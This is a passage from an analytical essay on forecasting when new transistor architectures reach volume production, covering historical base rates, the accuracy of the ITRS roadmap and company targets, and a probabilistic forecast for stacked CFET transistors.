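Strained silicon took 11 years, from 1992 to 2003. Kuhn (2010) dates the seminal transistor work to 1992 and 1994, so nine years is also defensible. High-k metal gates took seven years, from the University of Texas group's working transistors in 2000 to Intel's production in 2007.

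With intervals of 12, 19, 11 and 7 years, m is 2.443 and s is 0.409. The median falls to 11.5 years and the 80% range narrows to 5.4 to 24 years.

The range narrowed only because there are now four cases, which lowers t from 3.078 to 1.638 and slightly reduces the square root. The standard deviation rose from 0.325 to 0.409, so the narrowing doesn't reflect agreement between the new cases and the old ones. A forecaster can therefore narrow the range just by declaring more cases comparable. If new materials are easier to adopt than new shapes, as seems likely, the lower median is partly a mistake.

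The base rate also depends on the start date chosen for high-k metal gates. Gargini (2014), in *Lessons from Building a Global Technological Roadmap at the Innovation Frontier*, says they reached manufacturing "after 10 years of incubation". Counting from the start of chipmakers' research in the mid-1990s gives about 11 years. Using 11 years instead of 7 gives a median of 13 years and a range of 8 to 21. This mixes the start of a research programme with demonstrations of working devices, even though the resulting forecast looks better.

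### How much the start date matters

The table repeats the two-case calculation with other start and end dates.

| Clock starts at | Clock stops at | FinFET and gate-all-around intervals | Median | 80% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First working device | First volume production | 22 and 34 years | 27 years | 9–87 years |
| Device of competitive size | First volume production | 12 and 19 years | 15 years | 4–51 years |
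| Device of competitive size | TSMC's volume production | 16 and 22 years | 19 years | 8–44 years |
| Device combined with up-to-date manufacturing methods | First volume production | 5 and 5 years | 5 years | Not meaningful |

Moving the start date lowers the median from 27 years to 5, while adding the two material changes reduces it only from 15 years to 11.5. So establishing which stage a new transistor has reached is more important than refining the statistics.

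In the last row, the two intervals happen to be equal, so s is zero and the formula gives an implausibly narrow range of 5 to 5 years. Adding Intel's two material changes, which each took four years from a similar stage, helps a little. The four cases give a median of 4.5 years and a range of 3.5 to 5.7 years. That range is probably still too narrow, because all four cases are successes and three are from one company.

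The choice of start date has affected a forecast about AI. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) uses past transistor improvements to argue that unforeseen hardware improvements are "extremely unlikely". It gives Tri-Gate transistors about 24 years from a 1987 prototype to mass production, but also mentions a related FinFET prototype from 1998, which would make the interval 13 years. A design first built in 2023 would miss the 2043 deadline if it took 24 years to reach mass production, but would get there in 2036 if it took 13.

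The calculation from 12 and 19 years implies that a design that had reached competitive size in 2023 has about a 70% chance of being in production by 2043, if the industry adopts it at all. The paper's argument is stronger for designs that nobody had built by 2023, because invention and early research would take up some of the 20 years. Its cases were the first six transistor improvements that came to the author's mind, and those are likely to be ones that succeeded.

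### Updating on time already waited

A design that has already waited several years cannot have one of the shortest intervals, so the forecast has to change. Let T be the total interval and F(t) the chance that it is no longer than t years. If t₀ years have passed without adoption, then

P(T ≤ t | T > t₀) = (F(t) − F(t₀)) / (1 − F(t₀))

The left side is the chance of adoption by year t, given no adoption by year t₀. The right side is the chance of adoption between t₀ and t, divided by the chance of no adoption by t₀.

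Under the four-case distribution, a design that has just reached competitive size has a 39% chance of being in production within 10 years and a 70% chance within 15. If 10 years pass without adoption, the chance of adoption in the next five is (0.70 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39), or 51%, and the median for the total interval rises from 11.5 years to about 15.

| Years already waited | Chance of production in the next five years |
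|---|---|
| 0 | 8% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 51% |
| 15 | 48% |
| 20 | 40% |

The chance of adoption rises at first because the design is approaching the age at which earlier ones reached leading-edge chips. It then falls because a very long wait suggests that this is one of the slow cases. Someone who subtracts the years waited from the median would miss this pattern and, after 12 years, conclude that adoption was overdue.

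### Designs that never arrive

Everything so far assumes eventual adoption. A more realistic model lets some designs fail:

F(t) = π × G(t)

Here π is the share of designs that the industry eventually adopts, and G(t) is the distribution of intervals among the adopted designs.

Suppose researchers have demonstrated 100 designs at competitive size, half of which will eventually reach production. If the successful ones follow the four-case distribution, about 20 will be in production by year 10 and 35 by year 15. Of the 80 designs not in production at year 10, 15 will therefore reach it in the next five years. That gives each of the 80 a 19% chance, much lower than the 51% calculated without failures. The chance that a design will ever reach production has also fallen, from 50% to 38%, because the remaining designs include all the failures but only some of the successes.

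| Share eventually adopted (π) | In production by year 15 | In production by year 15, if not by year 10 | Ever adopted, if not by year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 70% | 51% | 100% |
| 90% | 63% | 43% | 85% |
| 50% | 35% | 19% | 38% |
| 20% | 14% | 7% | 13% |

If π is 50% or less, the forecast has no median date, because the chance of adoption never rises above 50%.

The record provides little evidence about the right value of π. Of the four "technology boosters" in the 2004 roadmap that could be scored, two became standard, which suggests a value of about half. None of Gargini's three candidates from 2017 has arrived, which suggests a lower value for new kinds of switch. Even a large company's backing does not guarantee adoption, as Intel's depleted substrate transistor showed.

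Outside the chip industry, Funk (2017) checked the "breakthrough technologies" selected by MIT's *Technology Review* in *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability*. Few had large markets, and only four had sales above $10 billion. The result shows how often promising technologies disappoint commercially, but it does not supply a value for π, because those technologies were more varied than transistor designs and were judged by commercial size.

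A forecaster has to judge π from the design itself. For a silicon transistor that several manufacturers are developing and that reuses most of the existing process, 80 or 90% seems reasonable. For a new channel material with no manufacturer committed to it, 20% may be too high.

### The spacing between changes

Another base rate is how long leading-edge chips keep one architecture. Planar transistors lasted about fifty years. FinFETs then lasted 11 years, from Intel's first production in 2011 to Samsung's first gate-all-around chips in 2022, or 14 years if the change dates from 2025. One reason to prefer the later date is that, a year after Samsung had started, *Semiconductor Crises and Roadmaps Rescues* (Gargini, 2023) still listed nanosheets as due to enter manufacturing in 2024–25.

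The spacing also differs by company:

- Samsung made its most advanced chips with FinFETs for 7 or 8 years before it introduced gate-all-around transistors.
- TSMC took 10 or 11 years.
- Intel took 14 years.

These are three views of one change, so they count as one case. The range formula can't be used because it needs a standard deviation, which can't be calculated from the one spacing completed since the planar era. A broader class of transistor changes gives much shorter gaps. By Gargini's dates, strained silicon, high-k metal gates and FinFETs entered manufacturing four years apart, in 2003, 2007 and 2011. Chipmakers can therefore make large changes to the transistor that often, but of these three, only the FinFET changed its shape.

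The time between past architecture changes is a better guide than the time from demonstration to production when researchers have already demonstrated a successor and manufacturers are waiting for the current architecture to stop improving. The time from demonstration to production is more useful for a design at an early stage, when the main question is how much work remains.

A new architecture has to be both ready and needed, so the later of the two estimates is usually safer. If gate-all-around transistors had taken 12 years from Samsung's 2003 device, as FinFETs did from Berkeley's, they would have arrived in 2015. But FinFETs had then been in production for only four years and still had several nodes of improvement left. Gate-all-around transistors entered production in 2022, 11 years after FinFETs, and the same gap would put the next change in 2033.

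### Are two cases just anecdotes?

A sceptic could say that two cases are only anecdotes, and that putting them into a formula disguises this. People do give stories too much weight. In an experiment Collins describes, participants chose between a treatment and a control with a 50% success rate. When the treatment had a 90% success rate, 90% of participants chose it if it came with a positive story, but only 39% did if the story was negative. When the treatment had a 30% success rate, 78% chose it with a positive story and 7% with a negative one.

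The participants let one story override good statistics, but a forecaster of transistor architectures has no larger set of statistics to ignore. The main risk is treating 12 or 19 years as a reliable estimate because the history behind it is detailed and familiar. Giving the range of 4 to 51 years guards against this by showing how weak the evidence is.

The formula cannot correct for cases that are unrepresentative or connected. The FinFET and gate-all-around intervals overlap by eight years and involve some of the same companies, and the success of FinFETs delayed their successor. Treating the two intervals as independent draws from one distribution is convenient, but the width of the range would not reflect any bias this introduces.

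Even so, the wide range makes some forecasts unlikely. The two-case distribution gives a new architecture an 8% chance of reaching volume production within three years of its first competitive-size device, and the four-case distribution gives it 3%. TSMC takes five to seven years for a node even when the architecture is unchanged, which also makes three years unlikely for a new one.

The IBM speakers whom McLellan heard in 2015 used the ten-year rule to exclude university designs from consideration for the 5 nm node. They could do this without knowing whether ten years was exactly right.

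Long waits are much harder to rule out with two cases than with four. The two-case distribution gives a 17% chance that an adopted design will take more than 30 years to reach leading-edge chips, compared with 6% for the four-case distribution. The difference comes almost entirely from whether the reference class includes strained silicon and high-k metal gates.

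## How accurate have the chip industry's own forecasts been?

The 2005 and 2007 editions of the industry's official roadmap both gave 2011 as the date for FinFET-like transistors, and Intel began production that year. Other editions gave dates that were wrong by up to four years, some too early and one too late. Companies don't look as far ahead when they announce dates for their own factories. Those dates are usually too early, by roughly six months for each year in advance that they are announced.

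### Individual forecasts

A forecast ten years ahead that misses by one year is better than a forecast two years ahead that misses by one, so it helps to divide the error by the distance:

slip per year of look-ahead = (actual year − forecast year) / (forecast year − year of announcement)

Hu said in 2000 that FinFETs would need about ten years, and they took eleven. His forecast's slip is (2011 − 2010) / (2010 − 2000), or 0.1. That is an excellent result, but the evidence that he made the forecast is his own account, given after the FinFET had succeeded.

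Two forecasts made before the outcome was known also did well. In 2002, Cleavelin forecast that non-planar transistors would take 7 to 12 years, and they took nine. In 2006, Mayberry estimated 2010, give or take a year, for Intel's Tri-Gate, and production began in 2011, a slip of 0.25. A list of slips leaves out failures such as Intel's forecast for its depleted substrate transistor, because Intel never adopted the design and no slip can be calculated.

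### How the industry wrote its roadmap

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS) was a joint forecast by the chip industry associations of the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Engineers from chipmakers, equipment suppliers, universities and research institutes wrote it in working groups. They published a full edition every two years, with forecasts for about the next 15 years. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2013) lists the contributors to one late edition by group.

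One group covered transistors, and its forecasts appear in ITRS's *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures and Emerging Research Devices* (2001) and in later editions of *Process Integration, Devices, and Structures* (ITRS 2003, 2005, 2007, 2009).

The group did not simply ask its members when they expected a new transistor. It began with a target for speed, which it measured by the delay of a single transistor:

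τ = C × V / I

C is the capacitance of the gate, V is the supply voltage and I is the current when the transistor is on. A smaller τ means a faster transistor. In the 2001 to 2007 editions, the target for high-performance chips was a 17% annual rise in 1/τ, because that was the historical rate. The engineers chose a gate length, oxide thickness and voltage for each future year, calculated the speed and leakage, and adjusted their choices until the results met the target. They scheduled a new material or structure for the year when the existing one could no longer meet it.

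In 2003, for example, the ITRS forecast that high-k insulators would be introduced in 2007, because the group calculated that the gate insulator would by then have to be equivalent to 0.9 nm of silicon dioxide. At that thickness, the material in use in 2003 would leak more than the limit of 930 amperes per square centimetre. Intel introduced high-k insulators in 2007.

This method could produce dates that were too early, because it assumed that transistors would keep getting faster at the old rate. But according to the 2003 chapter, the group also tried to delay the need for major innovations as long as possible, which would push the dates back. Some of the roadmap's accuracy may come from these two biases cancelling out.

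### The dates for FinFETs

The roadmap used the term "multi-gate" for FinFETs and similar transistors. It forecast that ultra-thin silicon on insulator (SOI), another design Hu had proposed to DARPA, would come first. The table gives the dates for high-performance chips.

| Edition | Thin SOI | Multi-gate | Years ahead, multi-gate | Error against Intel (2011) | Error against TSMC and Samsung (2014–2015) |
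|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITRS 2001 | about 2007 | about 2007 | 6 | 4 years early | 7–8 years early |
| ITRS 2003 | 2008 | 2010 | 7 | 1 year early | 4–5 years early |
| ITRS 2005 | 2008 | 2011 | 6 | None | 3–4 years early |
| ITRS 2007 | 2010 | 2011 | 4 | None | 3–4 years early |
| ITRS 2009 | 2013 | 2015 | 6 | 4 years late | 0–1 year late |

The 2001 date covers all "non-classical" transistors together, so it is a weaker forecast than the others. The five editions also come from one group revising its own forecasts of a single event, so they should not count as five independent tests.

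The 2009 edition missed Intel's date by as much as the 2001 edition had, although it came out only two years before that date. Intel had chosen Tri-Gate for its 22 nm node in 2008, but the ITRS group still described the choice between ordinary and SOI wafers for multi-gate transistors as open. The group had recently found that gates were shrinking more slowly than it had expected. In 2008 it pushed back its projected gate lengths for high-performance chips by three to five years, and in 2009 it pushed most of them back by another year. It also cut its target for speed improvement from 17% to 13% a year. These changes probably explain why the multi-gate date moved back by four years.

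The 2001 forecast also looks more accurate when judged by gate length than by date. The group expected 25 nm gates in 2007, the year it gave for non-classical transistors, and Intel's first FinFETs had 26 nm gates. The forecast was four years early because the group expected transistors to shrink faster than they did. The close match may be partly luck, since planar transistors would still have worked at that size.

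It is unclear which manufacturer's dates to compare with the roadmap's. The 2009 group wrote that companies would probably switch at different times, and its date of 2015 fits TSMC and Samsung well. In retrospect, later editions dated strained silicon to 2004, one year after Intel introduced it, and high-k metal gates to 2009, two years after Intel. An error of a year or two may therefore reflect a different definition of adoption.

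The 2003 edition forecast later dates for multi-gate transistors in low-power chips, with 2013 for cheap consumer devices such as mobile phones and 2015 for laptops. The 2013 date was one or two years too early, measured against production at TSMC and Samsung. The 2015 date was three years too late, because Intel was selling FinFET laptop processors in 2012.

### Did the roadmap foresee all this in 1998?

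The IEEE has reportedly said that the roadmap predicted strained silicon, high-k gates and FinFETs as early as 1998. The 2001 edition includes all three. According to that edition, however, the section on emerging devices, where the FinFET appears, was new in the 2000 update, which casts doubt on the 1998 date. Berkeley did not announce the name "FinFET" until November 1999, so a 1998 document could have discussed transistors with two gates but could hardly have singled out the FinFET.

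The 2001 ITRS also mistimed strained silicon. Its tables show no need for faster-conducting channels until 2010, and the chapter suggests strained layers for that period, but Intel shipped strained silicon in 2003. The high-k forecasts were much better. The 2001 edition expected high-k insulators in low-power chips in 2005 and in high-performance chips in 2007 or later. They arrived in 2007, as the 2003 edition had forecast, while the 2005 and 2007 editions forecast 2008.

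### The right technology or the right year?

Experts might be expected to know which technology will win and be unsure only about when. The roadmap gives limited support for this. In 2001 it listed five non-classical transistors:

- ultra-thin SOI, which found only a niche market
- the "band-engineered" transistor, a category that included strained silicon, which became standard
- the vertical transistor, which has not reached leading-edge logic
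- the FinFET, which became standard
- the planar double-gate transistor, with one gate above the channel and one below, which has not reached leading-edge logic either

The roadmap's table gave all five the same maturity, "Development", and the same timing, "Near Future", so readers could not tell from it which ones would win.

By 2009 the group was more definite, writing that multi-gate transistors scaled better than thin SOI and would be the "ultimate MOSFET". This was a good forecast for the following decade, but the group was still wrong about what would come first. In every edition from 2003 to 2009, it predicted in nearly the same words that the industry would adopt thin SOI before multi-gate transistors. It repeated this prediction in the 2011 edition, hosted by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018), even though Intel began making FinFETs that year.

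Repeated delays in the forecasts did not show which design would fail. Between the 2003 and 2009 editions, the forecast dates for thin SOI and multi-gate transistors both moved back five years, from 2008 to 2013 for thin SOI and from 2010 to 2015 for multi-gate. Multi-gate transistors entered production two years after the 2009 edition, but thin SOI never became the standard.

The last full edition had a similar mix of successes and failures. ITRS's *More Moore* (2015) listed gate-all-around nanowires among the challenges for 2015 to 2022, and Samsung began making nanosheets, a wider version of them, in 2022. This is a modest success, because the window was eight years wide. The same list included new channel materials that carry current faster than silicon. The only one in leading-edge production by 2022 was the silicon-germanium alloy in TSMC's p-type transistors.

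The IEEE then started a successor, the International Roadmap for Devices and Systems. In a white paper, IRDS (2016) forecast that the minimum dimensions on a chip would stop shrinking around 2024 and that chipmakers would turn to stacking components in three dimensions. The direction looks right, but 2024 was probably too early, since imec now expects gate pitch to keep shrinking until 2030.

### Faster transistors, but not much faster clocks

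A roadmap can give the right date for a new transistor and still be badly wrong about its benefits. In 2001 the ITRS projected that clock frequency, the number of processor cycles per second, would grow by 41% a year. By 2013 it projected 4%. Over ten years, frequency would increase 31-fold at the first rate and 1.5-fold at the second.

The target for annual growth in the speed of individual transistors fell much less, from 17% to 13%, which over a decade means a 3.4-fold increase instead of a 4.8-fold one. Power and heat limited how much of that speed a whole processor could use. The ITRS group noted in 2009 that designers were adding more processor cores and could run each one more slowly. A forecaster who used the 2005 edition's date for the FinFET would have been exactly right, but could not have relied on clock speeds continuing to grow as before.

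### Prediction or coordination?

Besides prediction, the roadmap's stated aims were to identify what the industry would need and to stimulate research into ways of providing it. Every edition also carried a warning that it ignored the commercial considerations behind particular products. By 2015, the ITRS described its task as both setting requirements and forecasting mass production 15 years ahead.

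These aims affect how much credit the roadmap deserves for being right. A new transistor needs new machines, materials and tests, and their suppliers have to start work years before a chipmaker buys anything. The 2005 and 2007 editions allowed a year and a half for final qualification and trial production, so a production date of 2011 required suppliers to be ready by about mid-2009. Intel made its FinFET test chip that September. If suppliers worked to the published date, the forecast helped bring about the result it predicted.

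Publishing a date can also make it wrong, because a company may try to beat it. The 1999 edition expected 65 nm gates in 2005, but two years later the ITRS group cut the 2005 figure to 32 nm, citing how quickly the industry had moved. Competition is a plausible reason for this speed, though the chapter doesn't say that companies were trying to beat the roadmap's dates.

Coordination works better for problems that companies share, such as lithography machines and reliability tests, than for a choice that one company wants to keep secret. For example, Intel had made its decision a year before the 2009 edition, but the industry's joint forecast did not reflect it. Only three companies now make the most advanced logic chips, so their own plans are a better guide to the next architecture than a joint roadmap.

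### Company targets

In its May 2011 slides, Intel scheduled its 14 nm node for 2013 and its 10 nm node for 2015. The table compares these dates with the results and also lists the three leading manufacturers' first targets for gate-all-around transistors.

| Target | Announced | Target year | Actual year | Slip per year of look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intel 14 nm | 2011 | 2013 | 2014 | 0.5 |
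| Intel 10 nm | 2011 | 2015 | 2019 | 1.0 |
| Samsung gate-all-around | 2019 | 2021 | 2022 | 0.5 |
| Intel gate-all-around | 2021 | 2024 | 2025 | 0.33 |
| TSMC gate-all-around | 2022 | 2025 | 2025 | 0 |

The targets were set a combined 14 years ahead and missed by a combined seven years, an average delay of half a year for each year of forecast. These figures are rough because they use whole calendar years. Intel began 14 nm production early in 2014, so that delay may have been only a few months. It also shipped a few 10 nm processors in 2018, and using that date would lower the average to 0.43 years.

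Intel's 10 nm node accounts for four of the seven years of delay. It used FinFETs, which Intel had been making since 2011, so a new architecture was not the cause. Intel had tried to shrink the chip's features unusually far without EUV lithography. Without this case, the average slip is 0.3 years. The three gate-all-around targets slipped by a year at most, so changing the transistor's shape did not cause especially long delays once a company had committed to a date.

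Announcements became more reliable as production approached. In October 2021 Samsung changed its target for gate-all-around chips to the first half of 2022, and it announced the start of production on the last day of that period.

### Correcting a roadmap date

For a company's target for its own factories, up to about four years ahead, a simple correction is

corrected date = target date + 0.5 × (target date − date of latest announcement)

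If a manufacturer announced in 2026 that it would produce a new transistor in 2030, the central forecast would be 2032. Slips in the table ran from 0 to 1.0, which gives a range of 2030 to 2034. A forecaster who considers Intel's 10 nm node an outlier could use a central slip of 0.3 and get 2031.

This correction does not suit an industry roadmap that looks four to seven years ahead, because the ITRS forecasts were sometimes too early and sometimes too late. It is better to keep the published date and allow four years on either side. That margin covers all five editions when they are compared with Intel, but it is based on a single change of architecture, and a larger miss would not be surprising.

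Both corrections apply to dates for volume production, so dates for the end of development, like those on imec's roadmap, need extra time added first. If the date is for the first manufacturer, a forecast for its competitors' chips probably needs another three or four years, based on the FinFET and gate-all-around records.

The 2003 roadmap gave a date for thin SOI, which never became the standard transistor, so adding a few years to that date would not have corrected the forecast. A forecast therefore needs a separate estimate of the chance of adoption, which should be lower for a design that appears only on a joint roadmap than for one that a manufacturer has assigned to a particular node.

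## When will stacked transistors and atom-thin channels reach production?

If chipmakers adopt stacked transistors (CFETs), volume production will most likely begin around 2036, with roughly a one-in-four chance that it begins by 2033. By December 2026, laboratories had built CFETs with gates as close together as future production chips will need, but the largest reported circuit contained only about a thousand transistors, and no manufacturer had announced a production date for CFETs. Transistors with channels a few atoms thick are further behind and may never be used in leading-edge logic chips.

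### Why stack transistors?

Designers build logic from small standard cells. The gate pitch sets the width of a cell, and the number of wiring tracks that cross it sets its height. Each gate pitch has to hold a gate, an electrical contact and the insulating spacers between them, and none of these can get much smaller. Shilov (2026), in *Imec's 2026 roadmap details 0.3nm nodes by 2038*, reports that imec expects the pitch to reach 42 nm at its A10 generation, around 2030, and to stay there through A7 and A5. (The "A" stands for angstrom, a tenth of a nanometre, and is as loose a label as the older node names.)

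The table compares cell sizes by multiplying pitch by height. The N2 figures come from Always Be Curious' *Decoding imec's new industry roadmap for Logic innovation* (2026) and the others from TrendForce's *imec Roadmap Extends to A3 by 2038* (2026).

| Generation | Year on imec's roadmap | Gate pitch | Cell height | Pitch × height |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N2 | 2026 | 48 nm | 132 nm | 6,336 nm² |
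| A14 | 2028 | 45 nm | 115 nm | 5,175 nm² |
| A5 | 2035–2036 | 42 nm | 64 nm | 2,688 nm² |
| A3 | 2038 | 39 nm | 50 nm | 1,950 nm² |

Cell area would shrink by a factor of 2.4 between N2 and A5. Most of that comes from the lower cell height, which contributes a factor of 2.06, while the tighter gate pitch contributes 1.14.

N-type and p-type transistors placed side by side need a gap between them, which limits how short a cell can be. Stacking them in a complementary FET (CFET) removes the gap from the cell's height, as imec's *CFET to complete the nanosheet family in the logic technology roadmap* explains. imec expects nanosheet cells to be at least 4.5 wiring tracks tall and CFET cells only three. Intel's researchers estimated that their experimental stacks made logic 30 to 50% smaller, according to BINUS University's *3D-Stacked CMOS Takes Moore's Law to New Heights* (2022).

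CFETs have competition, though. imec's *CFET technology moving forward, backed by integration efforts and DTCO studies* (September 2026) lists three options for A7: adopting CFETs, pushing nanosheets to their limit, or building a chip from bonded layers, each made with the technology that suits it. Huawei already sells phones with a processor that stacks blocks of logic instead of individual transistors. Ordinary nanosheets could also delay CFETs, much as better planar transistors delayed the FinFET.

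### Building one transistor on top of another

Engineers have two ways to make a CFET. In the monolithic method, they grow all the silicon and silicon-germanium layers at once and shape both transistors in one series of steps. The upper and lower channels line up automatically, but every etch and deposition has to work evenly down a very tall, narrow structure. In the sequential method, they pattern the two transistors separately. Each step is simpler, but they have to repeat some steps and flip the wafer twice, which distorts it and makes the connections hard to align. imec thinks the monolithic method will reach factories first unless alignment in the sequential method improves.

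Connecting the lower transistor is hard in either case because the upper one is in the way. imec found that making the contact from the back of the wafer works better. At first, the lower p-type transistor's source and drain grew partly from the silicon underneath, so their size varied and they left little room for metal. In June 2026 imec's engineers reported a process that puts an insulating layer beneath them early on. The resistance of the path into the transistor fell from 1,753 to 378 ohm-micrometres, the current rose fivefold, and the share of working lower transistors rose from 45% to 85%.

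That is good progress for a laboratory and still very far from a product. If failures are independent, the chance that all N transistors in a circuit work is

chance that the circuit works = yᴺ

where y is the chance that one transistor works. At 85%, a circuit with 20 lower transistors would work about 4% of the time. A circuit of a thousand transistors needs a y of 99.9% to work even 37% of the time. For half of all billion-transistor chips to be perfect, fewer than one transistor in a billion can fail. Spare circuits relax this requirement, but not by enough to change the picture.

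Chips also need transistors with several different threshold voltages, some for speed and some for low leakage. Manufacturers used to adjust the threshold by changing the thickness of the gate metal, but the gaps between nanosheets are now too narrow for that. They can instead add atoms such as lanthanum to the gate insulator, which form a layer of paired charges that shifts the threshold. The usual process requires more heat than a CFET tolerates well. imec's engineers reduced the heat by depositing the lanthanum between two thin layers of hafnium oxide, and measured a shift of about 30 millivolts, though only in the upper, n-type transistors. With a subthreshold swing of 60 to 75 millivolts per decade, that shift changes leakage by a factor of 2.5 to 3.

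Shilov reports that imec also expects stacking to increase heat density in proportion to the number of transistors, while the heat escapes less easily. Backside power makes this worse, but CFETs probably need it, since TrendForce reports that imec appears to treat it as a prerequisite. Intel has been making chips with backside power since 2025, so the industry already has some experience manufacturing it.

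The cost of solving these problems would be easier to justify if CFETs lasted for several nodes, but imec's *Advancing the development of monolithic CFETs* reports industry concern that they may not. A manufacturer has little reason to retool its factories and retrain its customers for an architecture it might have to replace one node later.

### What laboratories have built

The idea of stacking complementary transistors is nearly as old as the double-gate MOSFET. In 1980 James Gibbons and K. F. Lee at Stanford built an inverter in which one gate controlled two transistors, one above the other, using a film of laser-recrystallised silicon. Like Toshiba's upright transistor of 1988, the device has little in common with its modern counterpart except the principle.

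Clarke, in *IEDM*, credits imec with first proposing the CFET, and imec researchers used that name for it in 2018. Intel presented stacked n-type and p-type nanosheet transistors in December 2020. Three years later, TSMC showed its first CFETs at a conference, with a gate pitch of 48 nm (Gianfagna, 2025, *TSMC Describes Technology Innovation Beyond A14*). More than 90% of these transistors worked, and they carried about a million times more current when on than when off. At the same conference, Intel (2023) combined stacked transistors with backside power and direct backside contacts.

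TSMC followed its 2024 inverter with a much larger circuit in December 2025. EMSNow's *The 2025 IEEE International Electron Devices Meeting To Showcase Latest Technologies* describes it as the first ring oscillator of 101 stages made from monolithic CFETs. A ring oscillator is a loop of an odd number of inverters. The signal comes back reversed after each trip, so it never settles, and its frequency reveals how fast the transistors are:

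frequency = 1 / (2 × number of stages × delay per stage)

TrendForce puts TSMC's oscillator at around 1,000 transistors. By the arithmetic above, a circuit that large is unlikely to work unless nearly all its transistors do, at least on the best parts of the wafer. Intel's FinFET test chip had nearly three million times as many transistors two years before production. TSMC also presented what EMSNow calls the world's smallest six-transistor memory cell.

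Three companies presented further results in June 2026:

- Samsung built a stack with three nanosheets in each transistor at a gate pitch of 42 nm, the pitch at which imec expects shrinking to stall. VLSI Symposium's *VLSI2026 Technical Tipsheet Korean* (2026) calls this the most aggressive CFET scaling that could be industrialised.
- Intel made inverters at 45 nm with backside power and backside contacts, and put the p-type transistor on top for the first time, according to VLSI Symposium's *2026 VLSI Technical Tipsheet* (2026). They worked at supply voltages from 0.3 to 1 volt.
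- IBM announced NanoStack, which bonds a second layer of transistors over the first and staggers the two instead of aligning them. This is a sequential design, so each layer can use a different channel material.

The first two results matter more for a forecast than IBM's, which got more attention. IBM (2026) described a "0.7 nm" chip with nearly 100 billion transistors in the area of a fingernail. But the supporting experiments it listed were a bonding method, a test of two channel materials and a working inverter, so the 100 billion is best read as a projected density. The promised 50% gain in performance or 70% gain in energy efficiency over IBM's 2 nm technology is also a projection. IBM called the design, NanoStack, the first known three-dimensional nanosheet design, which is hard to reconcile with the stacks that Intel and TSMC had already shown.

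### What imec and IBM expect

IBM sees "a path to production in as early as the next 5 years", which means 2031 at the earliest. The company doesn't run a leading-edge factory, so another manufacturer would have to make the chips. More Than Moore's *IBM Announces 0.7nm Process Node, Introduces NanoStack* (2026) notes that the only direct licensee of IBM's 2 nm technology is Rapidus in Japan. Samsung, TSMC and Intel developed their own gate-all-around processes.

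imec's dates have moved later. The centre once expected CFETs towards the end of this decade. Its mid-2026 roadmap made them a candidate for A7, around 2033, and imec's *The near-term logic technology roadmap* says mass production is feasible only from that generation because CFETs are so much harder to build than nanosheets. A version described in Wccftech's *Sub-1nm Process Node Technology Won't Arrive Till 2034* has the first CFETs by 2034.

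The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *跟韬定律一个方向！芯片上下堆叠，商用要等到2036年* (November 2026) that imec's chief executive, Patrick Vandenameele, now expected real commercial use only in 2036, at A5. This is a second-hand paraphrase, and imec's own September article still says "most likely from A7 onwards". The two dates may be compatible, because imec's roadmap years mark the end of development. A technology could be ready for a manufacturer to consider at A7, in 2033, and reach the market one generation later. For forecasting volume production, 2036 is therefore the better reading of imec's view, even if the report exaggerates how much Vandenameele changed his mind.

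The far end of the roadmap has slipped further. Bits&Chips' *Imec's new roadmap extends to the angstrom age* reported that imec's 2022 roadmap put the A2 generation in 2036. The 2026 roadmap puts it in about 2041, so the expected date moved back about five years in four years.

### What the base rate gives

The two-case and four-case base rates both start from a device of competitive size. They need adjusting here because nobody had put CFETs into production by the end of 2026.

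Take Intel's 2020 device and the four-case version. The chance of production within six years, by 2026, was 12.5%, and within 13 years, by 2033, it was 59.6%. Since the first six years have passed without production, the chance by 2033 is

(0.596 − 0.125) / (1 − 0.125) = 54%

The table repeats this for other start dates and target years. All the figures assume that the industry eventually adopts CFETs.

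| Clock starts at | Cases | Median | 80% range | By 2031 | By 2033 | By 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| imec's proposal, 2018 | Two | 2035 | 2028–2086 | 25% | 39% | 55% |
| imec's proposal, 2018 | Four | 2031 | 2027–2046 | 47% | 60% | 74% |
| Intel's stacked devices, 2020 | Two | 2036 | 2029–2082 | 18% | 29% | 48% |
| Intel's stacked devices, 2020 | Four | 2032 | 2028–2046 | 39% | 54% | 70% |
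| TSMC's 48 nm devices, 2023 | Two | 2039 | 2031–2080 | 11% | 18% | 33% |
| TSMC's 48 nm devices, 2023 | Four | 2035 | 2029–2048 | 22% | 37% | 58% |

The 2018 rows are too optimistic because they count from a proposal rather than a working device. The 2023 rows are the best match, followed by the 2020 rows. TSMC's 2023 CFET had a gate pitch of 48 nm, the same as imec lists for N2, so by then the CFET had clearly reached a size that factories use. SemiWiki discusses TSMC's 2023 paper alongside the ten-year rule, which would put production in 2033.

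Counting from 2023, the chance of production is 11 to 22% by IBM's date of 2031, 18 to 37% by imec's date of 2033, and 33 to 58% by the later date of 2036. Meeting IBM's date would require nearly everything to go well. TSMC needs five to seven years for a new node, and at that pace a manufacturer that began work on a CFET node in 2027 would reach high volume between 2032 and 2034. Production in 2031 is plausible only if some company has already begun work and kept quiet about it, as Intel did with Tri-Gate for three years.

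The 11-year spacing between architectures also points to the mid-2030s. Adding 11 years to Samsung's start in 2022 gives 2033, and adding 11 years to TSMC's and Intel's in 2025 gives 2036.

If CFETs are adopted, it seems reasonable to put the chance that they reach production at 25% by 2033, 50% by 2036 and 70% by 2040. These figures give more weight to the timeline that starts in 2023 and reflect that no CFET node has been announced. They are a judgement, and someone else could fairly weigh the evidence differently.

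CFET adoption is likely but not certain. CFETs keep the silicon channel and reuse much of the nanosheet process. LaPedus lists imec, Intel, Samsung and TSMC among the groups that have worked on them separately for some time, in *Imec, TSMC, Samsung-IBM Make Progress With CFETs*. With an 85% chance of adoption, the overall chances become about 21% by 2033, 43% by 2036 and 60% by 2040.

### Signs to watch

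Evidence that a manufacturer can make CFETs in bulk, or has committed to selling them, would help much more in predicting the production date than another record for gate pitch. A new record would add little because Samsung has already reached the pitch that imec expects for A7. The table lists three signs of bulk manufacturing ability or commitment to sell, and how far ahead of production each came in earlier transistor changes.

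| Sign | Earlier lead time | CFETs in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A manufacturer assigns the architecture to a node and gives a date | 3–4 years (gate-all-around at all three companies) | None |
| A memory test chip with hundreds of millions of cells | About 2 years (Intel's FinFET) | A single memory cell and a ring oscillator |
| Version 1.0 design kits for customers | 1–2 years (TSMC's FinFET) | Early research on design tools |

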